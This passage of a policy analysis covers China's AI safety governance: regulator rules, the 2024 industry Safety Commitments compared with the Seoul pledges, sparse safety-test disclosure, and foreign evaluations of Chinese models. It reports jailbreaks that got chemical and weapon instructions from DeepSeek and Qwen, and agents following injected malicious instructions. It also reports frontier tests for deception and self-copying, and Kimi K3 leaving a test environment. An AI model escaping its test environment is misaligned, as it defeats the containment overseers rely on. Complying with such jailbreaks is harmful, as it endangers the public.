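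The same plan also leaves the industry plenty of room to grow. The NDRC promised regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try products under relaxed rules and, according to SBS, are meant to allow more trial and error. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports that the NDRC also plans transition periods to ease compliance and will keep encouraging open AI development. Since the NDRC's main job is economic planning, it seems unlikely to propose a law that would seriously slow Chinese developers.

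Wang also tied safety to China's standing. Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reports him saying that a Chinese model had recently helped to deal with an international security emergency. He was probably referring to Hugging Face's use of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in after more restricted American models proved less useful. He concluded that no single country could solve AI safety alone, though the example was also good publicity for Chinese open-weight models.

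He gave no date for the law or the standards. In December 2026 China still had no general AI law, and according to Chang Tsi & Partners there was no consensus that it needed one.

### What the dates say about rivalry

The order in which the CAC published its rules makes it unlikely that rivalry created the system:

| CAC rule | Public draft | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 |
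| Deep synthesis | January 2022 | January 2023 |
| Generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 |
| Labels | September 2024 | September 2025 |
| Human-like AI | December 2025 | July 2026 |

The CAC and two ministries issued the deep-synthesis provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The registry, the first duty to label and the safety assessment were thus in place or on the way before the generative AI race began. The American chip controls of October 2022 also came too late to explain them, because a draft of the provisions had been public since January.

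The generative AI measures are a harder case. ChatGPT, an American product, clearly prompted them, and the CAC had a draft ready less than five months after its release. But a regulator that already policed algorithms would probably have reacted to any popular chatbot, wherever it came from. Italy, which was not competing for the lead in AI, blocked ChatGPT over privacy at the end of March 2023, before the Chinese draft came out.

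Rivalry better explains the changes to that draft, which favoured developers. The CAC weakened the requirement for true and accurate output. The April text covered research and development, but the final measures exempt work that does not reach the public. The CAC also dropped fines of up to 100,000 yuan and a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content. The final text encourages home-grown chips and algorithms, which fits a government worried about falling behind. A weak economy and lobbying by companies would have pushed in the same direction, and the causes cannot be separated by their timing.

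The general law fits a similar pattern, although less closely. China dropped it from the plans in 2025, when DeepSeek had just shown that the country could compete and the government wanted AI in every industry. Geopolitechs observes that American companies were then citing China's lack of such a law to argue against strict rules in the United States. If each country holds back on lawmaking because the other does, rivalry can delay regulation even if nobody opposes safety. But official interest in the law revived in 2026, when the competition was at least as intense, so rivalry alone cannot explain the delay.

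The CAC also added duties for labels and AI companions despite competition with the United States. California had adopted its own law on companion chatbots in October 2025, with reminders for children every three hours, so the Chinese rules look more like a response to the product than to the United States. A notice every two hours may annoy users, but it does not slow the training of the next model. The Chinese state has been willing to regulate AI products that the public uses but reluctant to restrict AI development, which suits a government concerned with both domestic control and competitiveness. The life-cycle standards announced in November 2026 would therefore be a larger change than another rule for chatbots.

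## The safety commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies promised to set up safety teams, test their AI models before release and tell the public about the risks. These Safety Commitments are voluntary, but they go further than the CAC's filing rules in one respect, because the companies also promised to manage risks while a model is in development. AIIA, the industry alliance managed by the think tank CAICT, published the commitments seven months after developers from several countries made the Seoul Commitments.

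### Few Chinese companies at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments at the AI summit of May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he warns against assuming that those that did not sign were uninterested. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris (MLex, 2025).

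Far more of the industry signed the Chinese pledge than the Seoul commitments. The English text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business as signatories, along with the three companies that also signed at Seoul. Some signatories, such as China Mobile and the security company 360, are better known for other products than for frontier models. Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin had also joined by July 2025, but Moonshot had not.

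AIIA had tried self-regulation long before Seoul, releasing a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in May 2019 (New America's *Translation*, 2019). Even so, the content of the December 2024 commitments drew substantially on Seoul.

### The six pledges beside their Seoul counterparts

The table compares the Chinese pledges with the Seoul text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

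| Chinese pledge | What signatories promise | Nearest promise at Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| I. Safety teams | Name a responsible leader; set up specialised teams; define "realistic safety risk baselines"; take precautions with open-source releases | Assign roles and sufficient resources; set thresholds for intolerable risk |
| II. Testing | Red-team models before release or update; for large models, give priority to general abilities and to fields such as health care, finance and law | Red-team for "severe and novel threats", internally and externally; assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
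| III. Data | Detect poisoned training data; encrypt operational data; protect privacy and business secrets | No direct counterpart |
| IV. Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software; run penetration tests; prepare for incidents | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders; encourage outsiders to report flaws |
| V. Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Report abilities and limits; publish a safety framework by the Paris summit |
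| VI. Frontier research | Assess risks from agents and robots, including bias and "uncontrollable elements"; share findings | Give priority to research on societal risks; keep improving risk assessment |

Singer finds the two texts strongly similar, with some identical wording, and lists red-teaming for severe threats among their shared promises. But the Chinese text is weaker on this point than his summary suggests. Its signatories promise rigorous testing, but the fields they name are ones where customers would use the product. Testing whether a model gives sound legal advice will not reveal whether it can plan a cyberattack. The Chinese signatories also make no promise about outside testers, whereas the Seoul signatories agreed to consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments where appropriate.

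The Chinese companies promised more on data and infrastructure than the Seoul signatories did. Singer also points to their pledge on open-source releases, which has no equivalent in the Seoul commitments. This pledge is relevant to an industry that publishes many of its model weights, but the companies promised only "appropriate" measures.

Some omissions from the Chinese commitments matter less than they seem to. Unlike the Seoul signatories, the Chinese signatories did not promise ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images, but Chinese law already required labels. The Chinese commitments also do not mention biological weapons or any other specific weapon, but neither do the Seoul commitments, which let each company decide which "severe risks" its safety framework would cover.

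### Thresholds and the promise to stop

The most important difference is what a company does when a model is too dangerous. At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and monitor how close their models come. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue only if it judges that safeguards keep the remaining risk below that threshold. In the extreme case, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

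The Chinese companies did not promise to stop, and the closest their text comes is the "realistic safety risk baselines" in the first pledge. The later Chinese version refers to baselines that fit "actual needs" (符合实际需求), so a company could set them to suit its own business. The company does not have to publish its baselines or explain what happens when a model exceeds one.

Suppose tests before release show that a model could give a beginner substantial help with making a dangerous pathogen. A Seoul signatory with a threshold for this risk would have to add safeguards until the risk fell below the threshold, or withhold the model. A Chinese signatory would need a process for identifying and reducing the risk, but it could probably add a few filters and a warning in the service agreement, then release the model, without clearly breaking any of the six pledges.

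The Seoul promise has weaknesses too. Companies choose their own thresholds, and they can change their approach if they publicly explain why. Still, outsiders can check a company's decisions against a published threshold.

Singer suggests that Chinese policymakers may have found red lines too restrictive. Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and worried about lasting damage from its earlier crackdown on technology companies. That explanation would fit the competitiveness-first reading of China's safety policy. But Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all accepted the principle of thresholds at Seoul, so the government evidently did not forbid it. Another, simpler reason may be that AIIA needed wording that telecom operators, security companies and model developers could all sign, and many of them had no frontier model to set a threshold for.

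Signing the stricter text did not lead the Chinese companies to do more. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments, and calls compliance elsewhere patchy. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed published frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute could not determine how far two of the five had implemented their frameworks, and its best ratings relied on companies' survey responses.

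### The disclosures of July 2025

According to Concordia AI, after the companies had signed, CAICT asked them to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share how they evaluated risk and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both documents tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. CAICT therefore knew about this approach, which the Safety Commitments had left out, and was willing to recommend it to Chinese companies.

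In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done to meet the commitments, according to CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance. CAICT and AIIA published 43 practices on a website, covering areas such as team structure, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

There were 22 signatories by then, so the response rate was high for a voluntary scheme. However, Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the entries as brief summaries of common practices, "relatively generic" and without detailed insight into individual companies. They show that signatories use red teams, but do not give a customer enough detail to compare DeepSeek's testing with Alibaba's.

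CAICT's own report shows why even a sincere pledge to set up a safety team may achieve little. It says that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business department, although the work also involves research, IT and legal staff, and that a small department has difficulty getting a large group to act. The first pledge requires a responsible leader but does not give that person the power to delay a product.

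### A second text without signatures

On 26 July 2025, CAICT and other members of CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, presented an expanded version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the first five pledges essentially unchanged, rewrites the sixth and adds a seventh on international cooperation, public education and skills.

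AI Frontiers treats this as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". A critic of the article objected that the text was only a work plan, so companies had not yet been asked to sign it, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledges.

Neither description fits the document well. A work plan would normally contain tasks and dates, while this text consists of promises in the same style as the first. But the association's members launched it in their own name, and it lists no company signatures, so DeepSeek's absence is no evidence that it refused. CAICT said in its announcement that it would work with the signatory companies to implement the new text through disclosures and testing. Its report six months later still gave a number of signatories only for the original commitments.

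The changes to the sixth pledge matter more than the missing names. CnAISDA added a promise to assess and prevent misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", a term that the text does not define but that could cover weapons. At the same session, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned about misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so ignorance of these risks is unlikely to explain the vague wording.

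The revision also dropped the references to agents and robots and the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which was the closest the original came to mentioning loss of control. This is surprising because TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of its own framework less than two months later. The drafters may only have wanted a more general text, but companies that followed the new wording had less reason to study systems that act outside human control, just as agents were becoming more common.

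### What a signature costs and who checks it

Signing added little to what the companies already had to do. The filing rules required providers of public chatbots to test their models and check their training data, and any large technology company needs to protect its customers' data and its own servers. The main additions were safety research and precautions during development. The text sets no minimum for either, so a company with no concern about extreme risk could easily have signed.

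Companies may have had more to lose by refusing to sign than by signing. AIIA has sometimes helped to allocate subsidies, and Concordia AI notes that CAICT has a central role in AI standards and safety evaluations, so companies have reason to stay on good terms with it. The long list of signatories is therefore better evidence of AIIA's influence than of how worried the companies were about safety.

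The state connection also gives the pledges more weight than purely private promises would have. Singer points out that recommendations and a pledge from AIIA in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the current pledges also lead to binding rules, companies that built safety teams early will have less to change. But the pledges set no threshold, so a rule based only on them would lack one too.

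Verification is the weakest part of the scheme. In its January 2026 report, CAICT suggested that tests, sandboxes and work with third parties could in future help verify companies' disclosures, which implies that those of July 2025 rested largely on the companies' own word. CAICT has some of the expertise to test the disclosures, since the latest version of its safety benchmark covers frontier risks. But it also recruits the signatories and promotes the scheme, so publishing unfavourable results would embarrass its own project. Four signatories, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and China Mobile, also helped with the report in which CAICT presents the disclosures as a success.

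American companies have had similar trouble with voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments without being asked, and in a form that others can verify. The Chinese scheme made some progress on disclosure, though only after CAICT asked for it, and very little on verification.

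### Why it resembles Seoul

The similar wording is good evidence that CAICT learned from foreign practice, and its references to OpenAI and Anthropic support this. It was still drawing on foreign practice in January 2026, when its report advised developers to decide how much frontier risk they would accept and gave OpenAI's framework as the example. For ordinary compliance, such as privacy and content rules, the report used Alibaba as its example. Yet it summarized the Seoul Commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, and did not mention thresholds or stopping.

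Singer sees the decision to write a Chinese text as part of a pattern in which Beijing often launches a domestic version of an idea before joining an international one. Chinese origins give the idea lasting legitimacy at home. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, for example, came two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in November 2023. In January 2025, Singer hoped that the Safety Commitments would likewise lead more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul text in Paris.

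MiniMax and 01.AI were the only Chinese companies to join the Seoul commitments after the summit. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent stayed out. CAICT counted 20 signatories in September 2025, so no other Chinese company had joined by then. For most of the industry, the domestic pledge seems to have replaced the international one. It let companies show a commitment to safety without promising two foreign governments that they would hold back a dangerous model.

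AIIA published the pledges seven weeks before the Paris summit, so preparation for the summit may explain the date. It does not explain the follow-up well, because CAICT's deadline for details fell a month after the summit. A body that wanted only an announcement for Paris would not have needed to ask for those details.

Reputation also mattered. The Chinese version of the July 2025 text says that self-discipline is key to winning the trust of society (社会信任), while the English version says "the trust of the international community". CAICT's announcement also reported that foreign participants had highly praised China's voluntary commitments. Such praise is useful to a country competing with the United States for influence over AI governance, and companies can earn it without accepting a limit on what they build.

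Rivalry is a less convincing explanation for why the pledges were made. AIIA was drafting self-discipline rules in 2019, and the text it borrowed from in 2024 came from a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Chinese companies would probably have made some promise of this sort anyway. Competition may have made a promise to stop less attractive, but the American companies at Seoul accepted one while facing the same competition.

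## What Chinese developers test, publish and release

Nine leading Chinese developers released 857 AI models between 2021 and 15 September 2026 but published a safety-test result for only 31 (3.6 percent). The count, by the California technology research firm SemiAnalysis, covers Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. Nine of the 31 had a result at or before launch, and 813 models had no safety disclosure at all, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. At least seven of the nine companies had promised to disclose each model's risks by signing the Safety Commitments, though the count includes models they released before signing.

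### What the 3.6 percent measures

SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for named models. These could cover harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. General claims did not qualify, such as DeepSeek's statement in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and attacks its own models to find weaknesses, which gives no result for any particular release.

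SemiAnalysis searched model cards, release notes and technical reports, and did not extend a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). This rule lowers the share of models counted as having a published result. If a company tested its flagship, published the result and released the model in ten versions, SemiAnalysis would count one disclosure in ten releases. If all 857 models came in families of ten, and each of the 31 results belonged to a different family, 36 percent of the families would have a result. Actual families vary in size, but the example shows why 3.6 percent is a poor estimate of the share of important models with published tests. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their shares because companies name and divide their versions differently.

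Research models distort the figure much less. They make up 116 of the 857 releases, and without them the share would be at most 4.2 percent. The long period also lowers the figure, since few developers anywhere published safety results in 2021.

Two of the findings do not depend on how many minor versions a company releases. For 22 of the 31 models, the result appeared only after launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, though a company would need to test only one flagship to change that.

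Chinese companies also run tests that the public never sees. To file a chatbot with the CAC, a company must submit a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. The CAC therefore knows much more about these models than outsiders do. But TC260 did not design the filing tests for frontier risks, so the CAC may know little more than the public about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

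### Safety results from the developers themselves

DeepSeek has published at least one unflattering result. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a technical paper in which DeepSeek reported a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. The company said a separate "risk control system" had solved the problem.

The China Media Project tried a simple jailbreak on DeepSeek's website, where the company's filter was presumably running, and obtained instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and explosives. Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max gave similar answers, while OpenAI closed the testers' accounts after a single such prompt. The trial was informal, with no stated sample, and the instructions may be wrong even if they look convincing. Still, the trial suggests that DeepSeek's filter was weak even on the company's own service.

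Zhipu published cybersecurity scores when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent.

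These scores measure how good the model is at hacking, a dangerous capability, but Zhipu presented them as selling points, along with a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that it had identified. The scores do not show how often the model refuses a criminal's request, or what score would have led Zhipu to withhold the model.

### Chinese evaluations of frontier risk

The clearest Chinese rule for when to stop developing or deploying a model comes from outside these companies. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets two thresholds for each major risk. A model that crosses the yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment, a step that the Safety Commitments did not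 promise.

The laboratory then used the framework to assess about 20 Chinese and Western models. It tested whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, manipulate people, deceive their operators, copy themselves or carry out uncontrolled AI research. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

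Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* judged the findings similar to those of Western laboratories, despite the different political systems. This is good evidence that Chinese researchers take frontier risks seriously and can test for them. It is weaker evidence about companies, because the laboratory cannot make Alibaba or DeepSeek stop at a red line.

Concordia AI has continued this work with a platform that monitors frontier risks. It launched the second version at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026 and reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

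CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, is closer to the developers because it recruits them through AIIA. In July 2025 it tested 15 DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models and graded their risks, but it withheld most of the models' names, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Anonymity may persuade companies to take part, but it also means that customers cannot use the results to avoid the worst models and that a bad grade does the developer little harm. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reviewed three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025 and found that CAICT's stood out for its regular updates. The 2026 round also assesses how autonomously AI writes code.

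In July 2026, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another body under the ministry, began work on a separate benchmark. It argued that current frameworks were inadequate and invited companies and experts to help build a standard testing platform. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine automated stress tests with human review, covering 31 risks in five categories.

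TC260's 2024 document for chatbot filing also lists 31 risks. If the centre is using the same list, the benchmark will mainly standardise tests that companies already have to pass. None of the six dimensions explicitly covers weapons or loss of control, although "value alignment" could include some tests of whether a model obeys its operators. If frontier risk were the ministry's priority, the ministry would probably have named it in the notice. The centre was still recruiting partners that month, so the design could change.

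### What American and British evaluators found

Much of the outside testing of Chinese models comes from two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

CAISI's first major evaluation of a Chinese developer, in September 2025, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 had much weaker safeguards than the American reference models. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

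CAISI has an interest in such results because it is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, and the department also runs the chip controls against China. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists performance, cost and adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, none of which is a safety problem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI's interest does not make the figures wrong, and other researchers could repeat the tests because DeepSeek had published the weights. But CAISI chose what to measure and which American models to use for comparison.

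Later evaluations continued to cover both capability and safety. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2's capabilities, agent security and safeguards, using both its own tests and results reported by Zhipu. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. By April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model but was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

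The tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 are harder to dismiss as American advocacy, because AISI took part. The two institutes released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They used ExploitBench, with 41 vulnerabilities from the Chrome browser's software, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results:

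| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Tasks with full control of the target, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated company's network in one of ten attempts. The company had no active defenders, so the model would be less likely to succeed against a well-protected target.

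The American models were more dangerous on capability alone, but the institutes had switched off the system-level safeguards that are on in the public versions. Kimi K3 did not refuse any of this work, and its safeguards did not block it. A criminal may find a weaker hacking model more useful if the stronger one refuses to help or its maker closes his account.

In August 2026, researchers reported that Kimi K3 had left a test environment, as several American models had, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

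The US lead in capability gives only brief protection. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, but in one test they caught up faster. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's security researchers, who ran models on 100 randomly chosen hacking tasks. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 percent of trials and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while earlier models such as GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded. Anthropic had disclosed Mythos only four months before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants stricter controls on AI, so it has reason to stress the danger, but Zhipu's own published scores also show strong hacking skills.

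### How the companies compare in a safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on the same measures whatever their nationality. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts reviewed public evidence and company survey answers up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the overall grades and four of the six areas they assessed:

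| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | D- |
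| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and checks by outsiders. Zhipu and Alibaba did better on current harms, scoring higher than Meta and xAI. This is roughly what one would expect from companies whose regulator cares most about what chatbots tell the public. The reviewers thought the Chinese ratings largely reflected regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. They said that deferring completely to government guidance was "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential risk.

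The grades partly measure openness, so a company that tests a model carefully but publishes nothing gets little credit. Zhipu answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Most of the reviewers work at Western institutions. Still, the reviewers praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency toward misaligned behaviour.

Nationality explains only part of the ranking. America's xAI and France's Mistral failed alongside DeepSeek, and Meta failed on existential safety, as all three Chinese companies did. The largest gap is between the three American leaders and everyone else. Those leaders publish the kind of tests that SemiAnalysis could not find for any major Chinese developer. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, for example, OpenAI tested whether the model could help with each stage of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release of a pathogen.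 The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that OpenAI ran the final tests on the version it released and treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable share for American companies. Its counting rule might well produce a low figure for Meta or Google too, because they also release many versions of their models.

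### What happens to safeguards when the weights are public

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the controls it has on its own servers, such as filters that check questions and answers. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which someone with modest skill can weaken by training the model further on examples of answering them.

DeepSeek cited its risk control system as the answer to the high jailbreak rate, but the system works only where DeepSeek runs the service. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without it, so improving the system does not make downloaded copies harder to jailbreak. DeepSeek also cannot add safeguards it develops later to those copies.

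Publishing weights also has safety benefits. Chinese developers argue that security teams can inspect, modify and use open models for defence, according to The Straits Times. Chinese standards include a role for outside evaluators and security researchers in auditing such models. Foreign evaluators can examine the weights without the company's consent, which partly makes up for how little Chinese companies publish about their models.

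Whether these benefits outweigh the risks depends on the capability. Defenders can use a model that finds software flaws to repair their systems before an attack, although some will be slow to do so. There is no equally quick remedy for a population exposed to a new pathogen. Testing for biological risk before release is therefore especially important for open-weight developers, but SemiAnalysis found that these tests were among those missing.

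### Why developers behind the frontier publish weights

The company with the best model can charge for access and keep its weights secret, but a company with the second-best model has to offer customers something else. Open weights let customers use the model cheaply, adapt it and run it on their own computers, so their data need not pass through a Chinese company's servers. Publishing the weights also suits a developer that is short of chips, because users supply the computing power.

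Chinese developers also imitated DeepSeek. Nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 was open, and ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) reports that engineers and executives repeatedly credited DeepSeek's example. Open release did not originate in China, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese laboratories at first built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Meta released Llama while it was behind OpenAI, which suggests that a developer's decision to release models openly depends more on being behind than on being Chinese.

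Smaller developers such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A long safety review could hurt them more than it would hurt Alibaba or Tencent, which have other businesses to support them.

Publishing weights also has national advantages. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that open models make it cheap to put AI into Chinese factories, logistics and robots. The commission advises the US Congress on threats from China, so it tends to see an industrial strategy where there may also be many separate business decisions. Either way, safety was not the main reason for publishing weights. It may not be the main reason for restricting them either, since the limits on technology exports that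 Beijing proposed in October 2026 could cover weights for competitive reasons.

### A two-week delay

Zhipu gave up some of this speed when it released GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, while security partners it had vetted evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This is the clearest case so far of a Chinese developer delaying a release for safety. Zhipu appears to have made the decision itself, despite pressure to keep publishing.

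The delay did Zhipu little harm, however, and may have helped it. A model that needs a special security review sounds powerful, and Zhipu was already advertising its hacking scores. If a company with real safety concerns were twice as likely to accept such a delay as one without them, the delay would raise the probability that Zhipu's concern is real from 50 percent to 67 percent. It would still be very weak evidence about China's leaders.

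The restriction was also temporary, and Zhipu published the weights after the two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described Chinese laboratories as "forging ahead" with models that are better at hacking, while some American laboratories slowed their releases over security risks.

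American companies' restraint was not always voluntary. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, within days of its public release. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line.

Even so, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months, partly for tests. Chinese developers use those months to keep improving their models' scores. A Chinese company that tested for as long as Anthropic would appear further behind at launch, so competition with the American leaders gives it a reason to keep testing short. The same analysis puts xAI much closer to the Chinese pace, so an American company behind the leaders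 seems to respond to that pressure similarly.

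## The China AI Safety and Development Association

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that works to reduce the risks of AI, in some cases by testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities. China presented its version, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in Paris on 11 February 2025. The association brought together several of the Chinese scientists who have warned most clearly about catastrophic risk. But its main job was to represent China abroad, and it started with no visible staff or budget.

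### A network that formed without China

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The institutes test models for biological and cyber capabilities, study how a developer could demonstrate that a system is safe, and work with counterparts in other countries (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025).

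China attended the summit and signed its declaration, in which governments promised to support "an internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to build a network of institutes. China sent representatives but was not part of that group. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco. The ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but China was not a member.

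DigiChina lists three explanations that observers discussed in private, but it could not confirm any of them. Bureaucratic friction may have slowed China down, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared that they would announce an institute and then not be invited.

China's delegation in Paris took the second view, according to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*. It believed the Biden administration had used the network to standardise model testing within the West and so set rules without China. Kenya's membership is evidence against this view, though the department that hosted the meeting also ran the chip controls against China. China had no national institute in 2024, so nobody can know whether the network would have admitted one.

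### The scientists behind CnAISDA

Four people did much of the work that led to CnAISDA, and all of them had spoken about AI risk or control before the Party's Third Plenum made AI safety a priority in July 2024:

- Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. At the World AI Conference (WAIC) in early July 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a "new species" far more powerful than themselves and would be "eliminated" if they did nothing.
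- Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar, advises the State Council. He chaired the science ministry's advisory body that called in 2021 for AI to remain under human control at all times.
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. In 2019 she led work on a set of principles under which AI should be safe and controllable.
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

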